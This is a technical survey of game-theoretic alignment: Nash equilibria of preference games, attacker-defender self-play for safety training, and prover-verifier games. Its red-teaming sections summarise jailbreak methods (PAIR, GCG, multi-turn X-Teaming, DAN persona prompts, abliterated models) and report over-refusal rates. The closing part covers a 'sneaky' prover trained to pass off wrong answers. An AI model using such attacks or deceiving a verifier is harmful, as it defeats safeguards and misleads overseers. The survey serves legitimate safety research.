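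Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The algorithm returns either a random mixture of its policies or the policy with the smallest gap, which a developer would need some way to identify. The theorem covers any finite class of policies, which in principle includes a network whose weights have limited precision. But the class must contain the equilibrium and the exact result of nearly every update, and this is a demanding condition for a transformer. Round t uses on the order of t³ samples.

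### Algorithms for the original game

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO; Yue Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty for moving away from the original reference model. The model writes several replies to each prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and training raises or lowers each reply's log-probability in proportion to how far its win rate is above or below one half. This approximates multiplicative weights, so the theorem applies to the average policy, but the last policy can cycle.

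In Liu and colleagues' three-reply game, SPPO circled the equilibrium, as did an iterated version of IPO, which fits pairs by least squares without assuming a single score. Iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does assume a single score, swung between policies that each gave one reply almost every time. INPO converged, but to the penalised equilibrium.

COMAL, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, removes this error by making each penalised equilibrium the reference policy for the next round. Here are the first three rounds for the three-reply example, with β = 0.1 throughout.

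| Policy after | a | b | c | Highest win rate of any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 60.0%, by always choosing a |
| Round 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 52.7%, by always choosing a |
| Round 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 51.7%, by always choosing c |
| Round 3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 51.3%, by always choosing c |
| Equilibrium | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 50% |

The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy falls from 0.124 at the start to 0.039, then 0.016, then 0.007. Liu and colleagues prove that this divergence never rises and that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, for any positive β. They do not prove a rate of convergence. The theorem assumes that every round is solved exactly and that there is an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every reply the initial model can produce.

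Optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses past payoffs to predict the next ones, does not need to solve a whole game each round. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the algorithm's last policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game exponentially fast after an initial phase, even when there are many equilibria. The theorem covers softmax policies with one adjustable score per reply and, like COMAL's theorem, requires an equilibrium in which every reply has positive probability.

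### Can an equilibrium use every reply?

This condition is implausible for language. All the replies that an equilibrium policy uses must do equally well against it, so if it uses every possible reply, each one must win exactly half its comparisons with the policy's answers. Even a string of random characters would have to win half the time, and a single reply that always loses is enough to break the condition.

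Restricting the game to what the initial model can produce does not help, because a softmax gives every string some probability. A developer could exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which would remove most gibberish, but fluent wrong answers would still have to tie with good ones. Even with just two replies, both good, the condition holds only if each beats the other exactly half the time. With any even number of replies, it requires a numerical coincidence in the win rates, because otherwise no mixture can make every reply tie.

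The condition may be stronger than necessary. Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on random games with ten replies, including some for which the condition can fail, and the Nash gap shrank exponentially in every game. But they have not proved that this happens when the condition fails.

The guaranteed speed is also low when there are many replies. The bound on the length of the initial phase contains the factor N²/ε⁶, where N is the number of replies and ε is the smallest probability of any reply at equilibrium. With 1,000 replies, ε is at most 0.001, so this factor is at least 10^24. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are not tight.

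### A theorem for policies with shared parameters

Tiapkin and colleagues study policies whose parameters can affect many replies at once. In their basic method, self-play policy gradient, the model writes two replies, the judge picks one, and a gradient step raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, with a correction for the KL penalty. The latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the penalty is strong enough relative to how much the parameters can move the policy.

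To remove this requirement, they add a second KL penalty towards the policy from the end of the previous round. Together, the two penalties are strong enough for the gradient method to solve each round's game. Unlike COMAL, the method keeps its original penalty throughout, so it converges to the penalised equilibrium.

The main condition is a form of gradient domination, which rules out points where the gradient vanishes but a player could still gain. Tiapkin and colleagues verify it for a softmax with one parameter per reply and for policies in which every change to the parameters measurably affects the replies. Neither case covers the models they trained, which used LoRA adapters. These add the product of two small matrices to a network's weights, so doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the parameters without changing any reply's probability.

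The practical version, Nash Prox, also replaces the second reference policy with a moving average of the network's weights. This is easier to run, but it differs from the procedure in the theorem.

The table summarises what each theorem covers.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium it reaches | What converges | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalised game | Last policy | Tabular: a separate probability for every reply |
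| SPPO | Original game | Average policy | Tabular |
| INPO | Penalised game | Last policy | Tabular, with exact updates |
| COMAL | Original game | Last policy | Tabular, with exact solutions and an equilibrium that uses every reply |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original game | Last policy | Tabular softmax, with an equilibrium that uses every reply |
| Nash Prox, before the weight-averaging shortcut | Penalised game | Last policy | Parametrised, under gradient domination |
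| ENPO | Penalised game | Mixture, or best policy of the run | A finite class that contains the equilibrium and the updates |

### What the experiments measured

Several of these papers measure Nash gaps, but on small artificial games. Chen and colleagues used games with 10 replies for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. Their method reached the smallest gaps in both settings, while the gaps of the penalised methods stopped shrinking at a level set by β. Three methods that solve an inner optimisation problem at each step, including SPPO, failed to converge, possibly because Chen and colleagues allowed only ten inner steps. They lacked the resources to train a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues measured the gap of the penalised game in an artificial problem with changing contexts. Nash Prox had the smallest gap over 25 runs, and the other methods' gaps sometimes rose during training.

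For language models, the main results are win rates and benchmark scores.

| Method | Model | Judge in training | Judge in evaluation | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | The same | Beats INPO 51.3% and 55.2% of the time at two settings, iterated IPO 55.9%, DPO 70.6% |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | A preference model built on Gemma-2-2B | Gemma3-27B-IT | Beats online DPO 53.4%, online IPO 56.3%, its starting model 94.3% |
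| Direct ENPO, a simplified ENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Skywork reward model, 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 45.8% for INPO and 28.6% for the starting model |

As with a trained adversary, when a rival beats a model more than half the time, the model's Nash gap is at least twice the amount by which the rival's win rate exceeds one half. Under the judges used in evaluation, the gap was therefore at least 0.118 for the iterated IPO model and 0.125 for the online IPO model. The comparisons give no lower bound above zero for COMAL and Nash Prox, because none of the listed rivals beat them more than half the time. A proper test would require training a new model to beat them.

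The evidence that COMAL outperforms INPO is weaker than it appears from the table. COMAL's win rate of 51.3 per cent (413 of 805 comparisons) is less than one standard error above half. COMAL shared its first two passes through the data with this INPO run, then moved its reference policy and switched to a smaller step size, so either change could explain the difference. However, COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, while both INPO settings declined after the fifth. The comparison used each method's best checkpoint and the same judge that had guided training.

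Direct ENPO's advantage comes from using larger step sizes. At INPO's default step size, Direct ENPO scored 44.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below INPO. With a step size eight times as large, it scored 47.9 per cent, while INPO fell to 26.8, below the starting model. These results support Nan and colleagues' claim that their changes stabilise training. They don't test whether the game handles cyclic preferences, because a reward model that gives each reply one score cannot produce a cycle.

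In experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8 per cent of comparisons, although only IPO is designed to find the game's equilibrium. A method that wins more comparisons is therefore not necessarily closer to equilibrium in theory.

### Computing an equilibrium when the model answers

A developer can also apply the game without training the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes two ways to do this. The first, Best-of-Nash, draws N replies from a fixed model and has a judge compare every pair. It then solves the resulting zero-sum game by linear programming and samples a reply from the equilibrium. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with an optimistic self-play algorithm and uses the average of its policies. Both methods need the same number of comparisons, but Nash Mirror Descent takes much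 less computation afterwards when N is large.

The theorem bounds the gap under people's true preferences rather than the judge's. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of replies from the model, and let C be the "universal coverage", which is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest reply. With enough samples, Best-of-Nash has a gap of at most 3εC. If there are 100 equally likely replies, C is 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/300. For a language model with 10^5000 possible replies, C is at least 10^5000, so the bound is uninformative.

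Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, using a judge that is accurate on average but may be wrong about which of two replies is better. With K equally likely replies, one pair makes up only 2/K² of all comparisons, so an average error of ε allows an error of about εK/√2 on that pair. If the equilibrium depends on that pair, the algorithm cannot determine which reply to favour.

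In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 64 samples per prompt, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against the datasets' reference answers from 62.9 to 73.5 per cent on summarisation, from 44.1 to 68.8 on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9 to 48.8 on UltraFeedback. The last two datasets cover general helpfulness and instruction following. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged answers to 100 prompts from each dataset, and a draw counted as half a win. Nash Mirror Descent scored within about two percentage points of these results. Each prompt required 2,016 pairwise comparisons. A fixed reference answer is a weak test of an equilibrium policy, which is meant to hold up against opponents that adapt to it.

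### Is the equilibrium a good goal?

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, the equilibrium of the preference game is called a maximal lottery. Even a method that reached this equilibrium exactly would give people what they want only if maximal lotteries are a good way to combine their preferences.

One objection is that the equilibrium can ignore minorities. If 60 per cent of people prefer reply A and 40 per cent prefer B, the equilibrium always gives A. Advocates of preference matching would instead have the model give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. But that policy wins only 46 per cent of comparisons against a model that always gives A, so matching these preferences means giving up the equilibrium's guarantee of at least 50 per cent.

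A KL penalty spreads probability across replies, but the resulting probabilities don't generally match preferences. If the reference model gives replies A and B equal probability, the penalised equilibrium matches a 60/40 preference split when the penalty strength β is about 0.25, but a 90/10 split only when β is about 0.18, so no single β can match preferences on two prompts with these different splits.

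Preference matching also has a problem with language, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose that most people prefer answer A to answer B, but B has ten equally good phrasings. If each reply's probability must match its pairwise odds against A, the phrasings of B together receive 87 per cent of the probability. The equilibrium still always gives A.

Fitting a single score has a similar problem. In the three-reply example, if the data contain every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives reply a the highest score. If reply c has three phrasings instead of one, reply b gets the highest score, although a still beats b 90 per cent of the time. The equilibrium keeps the same total probability on c and divides it among the phrasings.

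Smith consistency is a different requirement. The Smith set is the smallest group of replies that each beat every reply outside the group more than half the time, and a consistent method should choose only from this set. The original game's equilibrium passes. If it gave some probability to replies outside the set, an opponent could use only the part of the equilibrium policy inside the set. That opponent would tie on average against the inside part and beat the outside part, which contradicts the 50 per cent guarantee. (If the equilibrium used no replies from the set, any reply in the set would beat it.)

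The penalised equilibrium is not Smith consistent, because it gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce. At β = 0.1, losing every comparison reduces a reply's probability only by a factor of about 150 relative to a reply that wins half. At β = 0.01, the factor is about e^50. A small penalty therefore comes close to Smith consistency unless the reference model gives bad replies almost all the probability. By Nan and colleagues' argument, however, a small penalty can also make good replies much harder to find if the reference model rarely writes them.

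The game also does not account for how strongly people feel. If 51 per cent slightly prefer one reply and the other 49 per cent find it harmful, the equilibrium is to always give that reply. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to the same comparisons would favour it too, because the data include only which reply each person chose. To take the harm into account, a developer would have to collect severity ratings or rule out harmful replies separately.

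## What does an equilibrium promise when one model is trained to attack another?

Developers test a model's safety by red teaming, in which people or other models write prompts designed to draw harmful replies. If a developer trains an attacker and a defender together, the attacks can adapt as the defender improves. If the game is zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against every attacker in the game. How much safety this provides depends on what the reward measures and which attackers the game includes.

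### Self-RedTeam and its theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a seed prompt, disguising harmful seeds and making benign ones look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The benign seeds prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

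The theory uses a simplified game. A reward model gives each reply a score between −1 and 1, where an unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe reply scores 0 or more. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it. Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's payoff to −1.
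2. The attacker's equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must also be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse every prompt and earn at least 0, so its policy is not a best response.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one.

### Approximate equilibria and random replies

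Let V be the defender's current payoff, and V(s) its payoff if the attacker always sends prompt s. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. Refusing everything would earn at least 0, so V is at least −ε. Always sending s can lower the defender's payoff by at most ε, so

V(s) ≥ V − ε ≥ −2ε.

If the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, V(s) is either −1 or at least 0, so any ε below ½ rules out unsafe replies.

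Language models usually sample their replies, however, and V(s) is then only an average. Let q be the probability of an unsafe reply to s, and h the average score of the safe replies. Then

V(s) = (1 − q)h − q, so q ≤ (h + 2ε)/(1 + h).

If every safe reply is a refusal, h is 0 and at most a fraction 2ε of the replies are unsafe. If the safe replies are as helpful as possible, h is 1 and the bound rises to ½ + ε.

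Even an exact equilibrium can include unsafe replies. Suppose the best reply to prompt P is a refusal, which scores 0, while prompt Q has a helpful reply that scores 1 and an unsafe one that scores −1. The attacker always sends P, which the defender refuses. If sent Q, the defender would answer helpfully half the time and unsafely half the time. The attacker gains nothing by switching to Q, where the average score is also 0. The defender gains nothing by improving its replies to Q, because the attacker never sends it. Unsafe replies can occur at an exact equilibrium only on prompts the attacker never sends, because on any other prompt the defender would gain by refusing instead.

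Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They instead use subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter solution in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every possible reply is then safe if each prompt has some safe fallback. This guarantee also weakens less when the solution is only approximate. If the defender's average score on every prompt is within ε of the best available, the probability of an unsafe reply is at most ε. But training only improves replies to prompts that the attacker sends, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact solution is generally intractable for language models.

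### The rewards used in training

Self-RedTeam's training rewards differ from those in the theorem. A classifier labels the prompt as harmful or benign. It also labels the reply as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or an answer. Let H be the size of the reward for harmlessness, and F the size of the reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer. The attacker receives the negative of each amount below.

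| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless refusal | H + F |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | H − F |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −H − F |
| Benign | Harmless answer | H + F |
| Benign | Harmless refusal | H − F |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −H + F |

With these rewards, an unsafe reply can still get a non-negative score. If H equals F, a harmful answer to a prompt labelled benign earns 0, the same as a refusal.

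A different argument gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem. A defender that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one harmlessly would earn H + F on every prompt, the highest possible reward. If the defender can play this policy, the value of the game is H + F. At an exact equilibrium, the defender's average reward on every prompt must equal this maximum, so every reply must be correct, even if the defender samples its replies. At an approximate equilibrium, the average on a prompt can fall short by at most 2ε. A harmful answer lowers the reward by at least 2H, so the probability of one on any prompt is at most ε/H.

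Training also rewards both roles for following a format and rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as constraints on the policies, so that the game stays zero-sum. One of their constraints forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts. This rules out always refusing, the policy their proof relies on, but still allows the ideal policy above. The KL penalties are a separate complication, because the attacker's choice of prompts affects the defender's penalty.

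### What "any prompt" covers

The proof assumes the attacker could switch to any prompt that draws an unsafe reply. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites a given seed in a single message, so the game doesn't include attacks spread over several turns. An attacker network may also be unable to write some prompts that a person could.

A KL penalty can keep the attacker from using a prompt that its reference model rarely writes, even if the defender always fails on it, just as it can discourage rare replies in a preference game. Self-RedTeam uses β = 0.01. At that value, if the attacker lowers the defender's score from 0 to −1 by always sending one prompt, the penalty exceeds the gain when the reference model writes that prompt with a probability below e^(−100). A 100-token prompt has about that probability if each token has a probability of 37 per cent.

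"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as harmless, that reply can be part of an equilibrium.

### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and an "abliterated" version of Llama with most of its refusals removed. They mixed in supervised training on each model's own earlier answers to preserve its conversational ability. They tested safety on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attacks that adapt to the model. The table shows percentages for two sets of disguised harmful prompts and one set of benign prompts that look harmful, before and after training.

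| Model | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

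Attacks became much less successful, and over-refusal rose only slightly except in the abliterated model. Hidden reasoning helped limit over-refusal. Without it, and without the supervised data, the ordinary Llama answered only 52.8 per cent of the benign prompts. For the 14B Qwen model, the supervised data raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 21.0 to 38.1 per cent, but also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent.

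The trained models were still far from the equilibrium in the theorem. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after each failed attempt, succeeded against the trained 7B Qwen model in 18.5 per cent of cases, down from 30.5. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, succeeded in 80 per cent, down from 88. During training, however, the share of harmless replies to the model's own attacks came close to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training reached the safe region, but an attacker trained alongside the defender can miss weaknesses that a new attacker finds.

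Training against an adapting attacker helped most on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the seeds. Self-play beat training on fixed attacks there for all five models when both methods included the supervised data. On HarmBench's disguised prompts, self-play did better for three models and slightly worse for two. It also used 50 per cent more training samples, so the attacker's adaptation may not explain the whole advantage.

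Self-play also made the attacks more varied. By a measure of similarity in meaning, they were 17.8 per cent more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. Each attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8 per cent of its attacks in self-play and 86.3 per cent against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacks. This is a clear improvement, but the self-play attacks still fall well short of covering every possible prompt.

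### AdvGame and the case against opposed rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that opposed rewards make the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by steering towards safe, related information. An attacker with the opposite reward succeeds whenever it makes the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish does neither.

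Their alternative, AdvGame, trains a separate attacker and defender, whose goals swap between harmful and benign seeds. On harmful seeds, the defender is rewarded for deflecting and the attacker for getting it to comply. On benign seeds, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect. A judge model compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately, and an attack that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that preserves it.

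For a harmful seed, suppose the defender earns 1 for deflecting and 0 for complying or writing gibberish. If the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker would earn the same for compliance as for gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker earns 1 if the defender complies and 0 otherwise. The two rewards then add up to 1 unless the reply is gibberish, so the game is close to constant-sum when the defender writes coherently.

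The objection is weaker against the rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses. If its classifier labels gibberish as a harmless answer, gibberish earns the defender the full H + F on a benign prompt and H − F on a harmful one. The attacker still gets a higher reward from a harmful answer, which gives the defender −H − F.

### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium if both players can set the probability of every text separately. The defender's best distribution of replies to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The KL penalty makes the defender's problem strongly concave, so each prompt has exactly one such distribution. Given those replies, the attacker's problem for each seed also has exactly one solution.

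Like the defender in *MAGIC*, this one responds optimally to every prompt, but the penalty keeps some probability on unsafe replies. With AdvGame's β of 0.1 and its assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, the equilibrium odds of deflecting rather than complying are the reference model's odds multiplied by the tenth power of the judge's odds. This factor is about 3.5 billion if the judge prefers deflection in 90 per cent of comparisons, but 1,024 if it does so in only two thirds. In the second case, an attack that made the reference model 1,000 times as likely to comply as to deflect would succeed about half the time.

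The argument also assumes that the defender knows which seed the prompt came from. As Paulus and colleagues note, the trained defender sees only the prompt and has to infer whether the seed was harmful. Some prompts could come from either kind of seed. If the defender complies with such a prompt, the attacker's best response is to use it for harmful seeds. The defender's best response is then to deflect it, and the attacker's is then to use it for benign seeds. These best responses cycle, as in matching pennies, so the defender's best response does depend on the attacker's policy.

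### How AdvGame compares with Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared their main version of AdvGame with Self-RedTeam. GCG, one of the adaptive attacks, optimises often unreadable strings of characters. ArenaHard measures general usefulness. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | PAIR | GCG | Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | ArenaHard |
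|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

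AdvGame was much more robust than Self-RedTeam to natural-language attacks, but about equally robust to GCG, which AdvGame's training does not target. AdvGame's Llama model also refused many benign prompts. DAN prompts, which ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, succeeded 42.0 per cent of the time against that model and 32.3 per cent against Self-RedTeam.

The comparison does not show that AdvGame's rewards caused the improvement, because AdvGame also used separate models, a larger judge and far more computing power. It trained for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs for Self-RedTeam. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model from the public code. It answered 72.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, while Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for the Self-RedTeam model they trained.

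Other tests on Qwen suggest that training details mattered more than the attacker's adaptation. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent when the attacker learned only to follow the required format, and to 30.8 per cent when the judge scored replies separately. It rose to 49.5 per cent, worse than Self-RedTeam's 41.1, when AdvGame generated training text with each model's current weights instead of the usual moving average. None of these tests isolates the effect of the swapped rewards or the separate weights.

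### One model or two?

Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles for two reasons. A second model would double the memory or require moving weights on and off the GPUs. They also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of overfitting to another model's attacks. They normalise the training signal separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards.

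Paulus and colleagues reply that sharing weights entangles the two roles and can lead the attacker to refuse its task. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Self-RedTeam gives the two roles different instructions, but a user with access to the weights could supply the attacker's instructions. Wen and colleagues similarly object that opposing goals produce conflicting gradients in shared weights. They train separate models with nearly opposed rewards, so a developer can reject shared weights without adopting AdvGame's rewards.

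Self-RedTeam's attackers did sometimes refuse, at a rate of 25.3 per cent for Llama, 7.2 per cent for its abliterated version and no more than 0.11 per cent for any Qwen model. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's original safety training. Giving the attacker separate weights does not remove that cause, and Paulus and colleagues used an abliterated Llama as their attacker because the ordinary one refused. But the abliterated model in Self-RedTeam began with almost no refusals, so its 7.2 per cent refusal rate suggests that the defender's training also affected the attacker.

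Using separate models also lets a developer train the attacker first. Wen and colleagues begin by training their attacker on supervised examples of 20 rewriting strategies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also pre-trains the attacker, so that the defender does not dominate.

### Training two models to cooperate on safety

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the attacker and trains two models to cooperate, a method called WaltzRL. A conversation model writes a reply, and a feedback model labels it as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. Unless the label is satisfactory, the feedback model suggests changes and the conversation model revises the reply. The developer deploys both models together.

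The conversation model receives a reward of 1 for a reply that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model receives the change in this reward from the first reply to the revision, if its labels are correct. Because the feedback model cannot influence the first reply, its best responses are the same as if it received a share in the final reward, apart from the label and format terms.

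Like other games with a shared interest, this one can have a poor equilibrium. If the feedback model makes useless suggestions and the conversation model ignores all feedback, neither gains by changing its behavior alone. WaltzRL first trains the feedback model while the conversation model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues do this to teach the feedback model the format and labels, but it also gives that model a partner that already responds to suggestions.

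Starting from two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, WaltzRL reduced average attack success over three benchmarks from 26.5 to 3.7 per cent, and average over-refusal over two benchmarks from 25.7 to 7.6 per cent. Both rates were higher when the conversation model was trained alone on the same reward (12.2 and 8.6 per cent) or kept fixed throughout (5.1 and 14.2 per cent), so training both models helped.

WaltzRL's prompts come from fixed datasets, so its equilibrium concerns how well the two models work together on those prompts, not how they respond to an attacker that searches for new ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the pair to be harder to attack because an attack must succeed against both models.

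| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | WaltzRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Opposed, apart from penalties and terms for format and intent | Each model's goal depends on the seed, and gibberish helps neither | Both models gain from better replies |
| Models | One in both roles | Two, with only the defender meant to answer users | Two, deployed together |
| What an exact equilibrium would give | On every prompt the attacker could send, an average reward at least as high as the value | The best penalised reply to every prompt, if the defender knew the seed | No gain for either model from changing alone |
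| Main gap in the claim | No guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium | The trained defender does not know the seed | No adaptive attacker in training |

The three designs can't be ranked by their published attack success rates either. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B before each paper's training has an attack success rate of 67.5 per cent in the Self-RedTeam paper, 58.6 per cent in the AdvGame paper and 39.0 per cent in the WaltzRL paper. These differences for the same model are larger than the difference between the rates after training, which are 6.4 per cent for AdvGame and 4.6 per cent for WaltzRL.

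## What does an equilibrium promise when one model must convince another?

A developer may want a model to solve problems whose solutions are hard to check. The developer can reward the model for convincing a weaker model, or a person, that its solution is right. At an equilibrium of this game, the weaker party may have a reliable way to tell right from wrong, or it may ignore the stronger model's arguments entirely. Which of these happens depends on who commits first and on what the weaker party can check.

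### Shared and opposed interests in one game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover-verifier games for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends a message that the verifier uses to choose an answer. The verifier's payoff rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's payoff rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", regardless of the correct answer. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". The aim is a verifier that some prover can convince of every true "yes" (completeness) and that no prover can convince of a false one (soundness).

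If the prover's interests never oppose the verifier's, training gives the verifier no incentive to check the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues showed this with images that contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of each image, and the prover advised it where to look. They trained one verifier with a prover that always argued for "red" and another with a prover that always argued for the truth. They then froze each verifier and trained its prover further to obtain the answer "red". Both verifiers still accepted every true claim. The verifier trained with the "red" prover rejected nearly all false claims, while the other rejected none. A cooperative prover can send a code for the answer, so the verifier never has to look at the image.

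### Why the order of moves matters

In a simplified version of another of their examples, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the prover sees it. The prover can send a proof of 1 only if the input is 1, and a proof of 0 only if it is 0, but it can always send a blank message. The verifier states a probability, between 0.01 and 0.99, that the input is 1. Its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the true input. The prover's loss is −ln of the probability the verifier gave to 1.

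In the equilibrium the designer wants, the prover sends a proof of 1 whenever it can, and the verifier states 0.99 after such a proof and 0.01 otherwise, which gives the verifier a loss of 0.01. In another equilibrium, the prover always sends a blank message and the verifier always states ½, so both have a loss of 0.69. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore a proof and the prover never sends one. The Nash gap is therefore zero, even though the players communicate nothing. Similarly, a defender can be at equilibrium even if it would reply unsafely to prompts that the attacker never sends.

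If the verifier commits to its policy first, this useless equilibrium disappears. When the verifier commits to trusting proofs of 1, the prover does best by sending them, and the verifier's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. Game theorists call the solution of a game with a leader and a follower a Stackelberg equilibrium.

If the prover commits first, it does best in the useless outcome. The verifier responds to each message with the probability that the input is 1 given that message, and these probabilities average ½ whatever the prover does. Because −ln is convex, the prover's average loss is lowest when the probabilities do not vary, that is, when its messages reveal nothing about the input. Its loss is then 0.69, compared with 2.31 if it sends every proof it can.

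Anil and colleagues analysed all eight orders in which the players can choose their policies and the problem can appear.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier first, with the problem appearing before or after the prover's choice | Exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both players at once, then the problem | Every complete and sound protocol, and some useless ones |
| Prover, verifier, problem | The prover hides information |
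| The four orders in which the problem appears before the verifier's choice | The verifier can fix the right answer for that one problem and learn no way of checking |

Even with the best order of moves, the prover's messages must carry evidence. If the prover could send every message for either input, it would always send the one the verifier trusted most, and the verifier would learn nothing in any equilibrium.

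Anil and colleagues prove, for this small game only, that gradient training can avoid the useless equilibrium. If both players learn at once, with a small penalty on verifier overconfidence, they reach the wanted equilibrium as long as the prover starts out sending every permitted message with nonzero probability. The prover then sometimes sends a proof of 1, and only when the input is 1, so the verifier learns to trust these proofs and the prover learns to send them.

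### Provers and verifiers that are language models

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family. A prover wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller verifier scored them. The same model played two provers, depending on its instructions. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, while the "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

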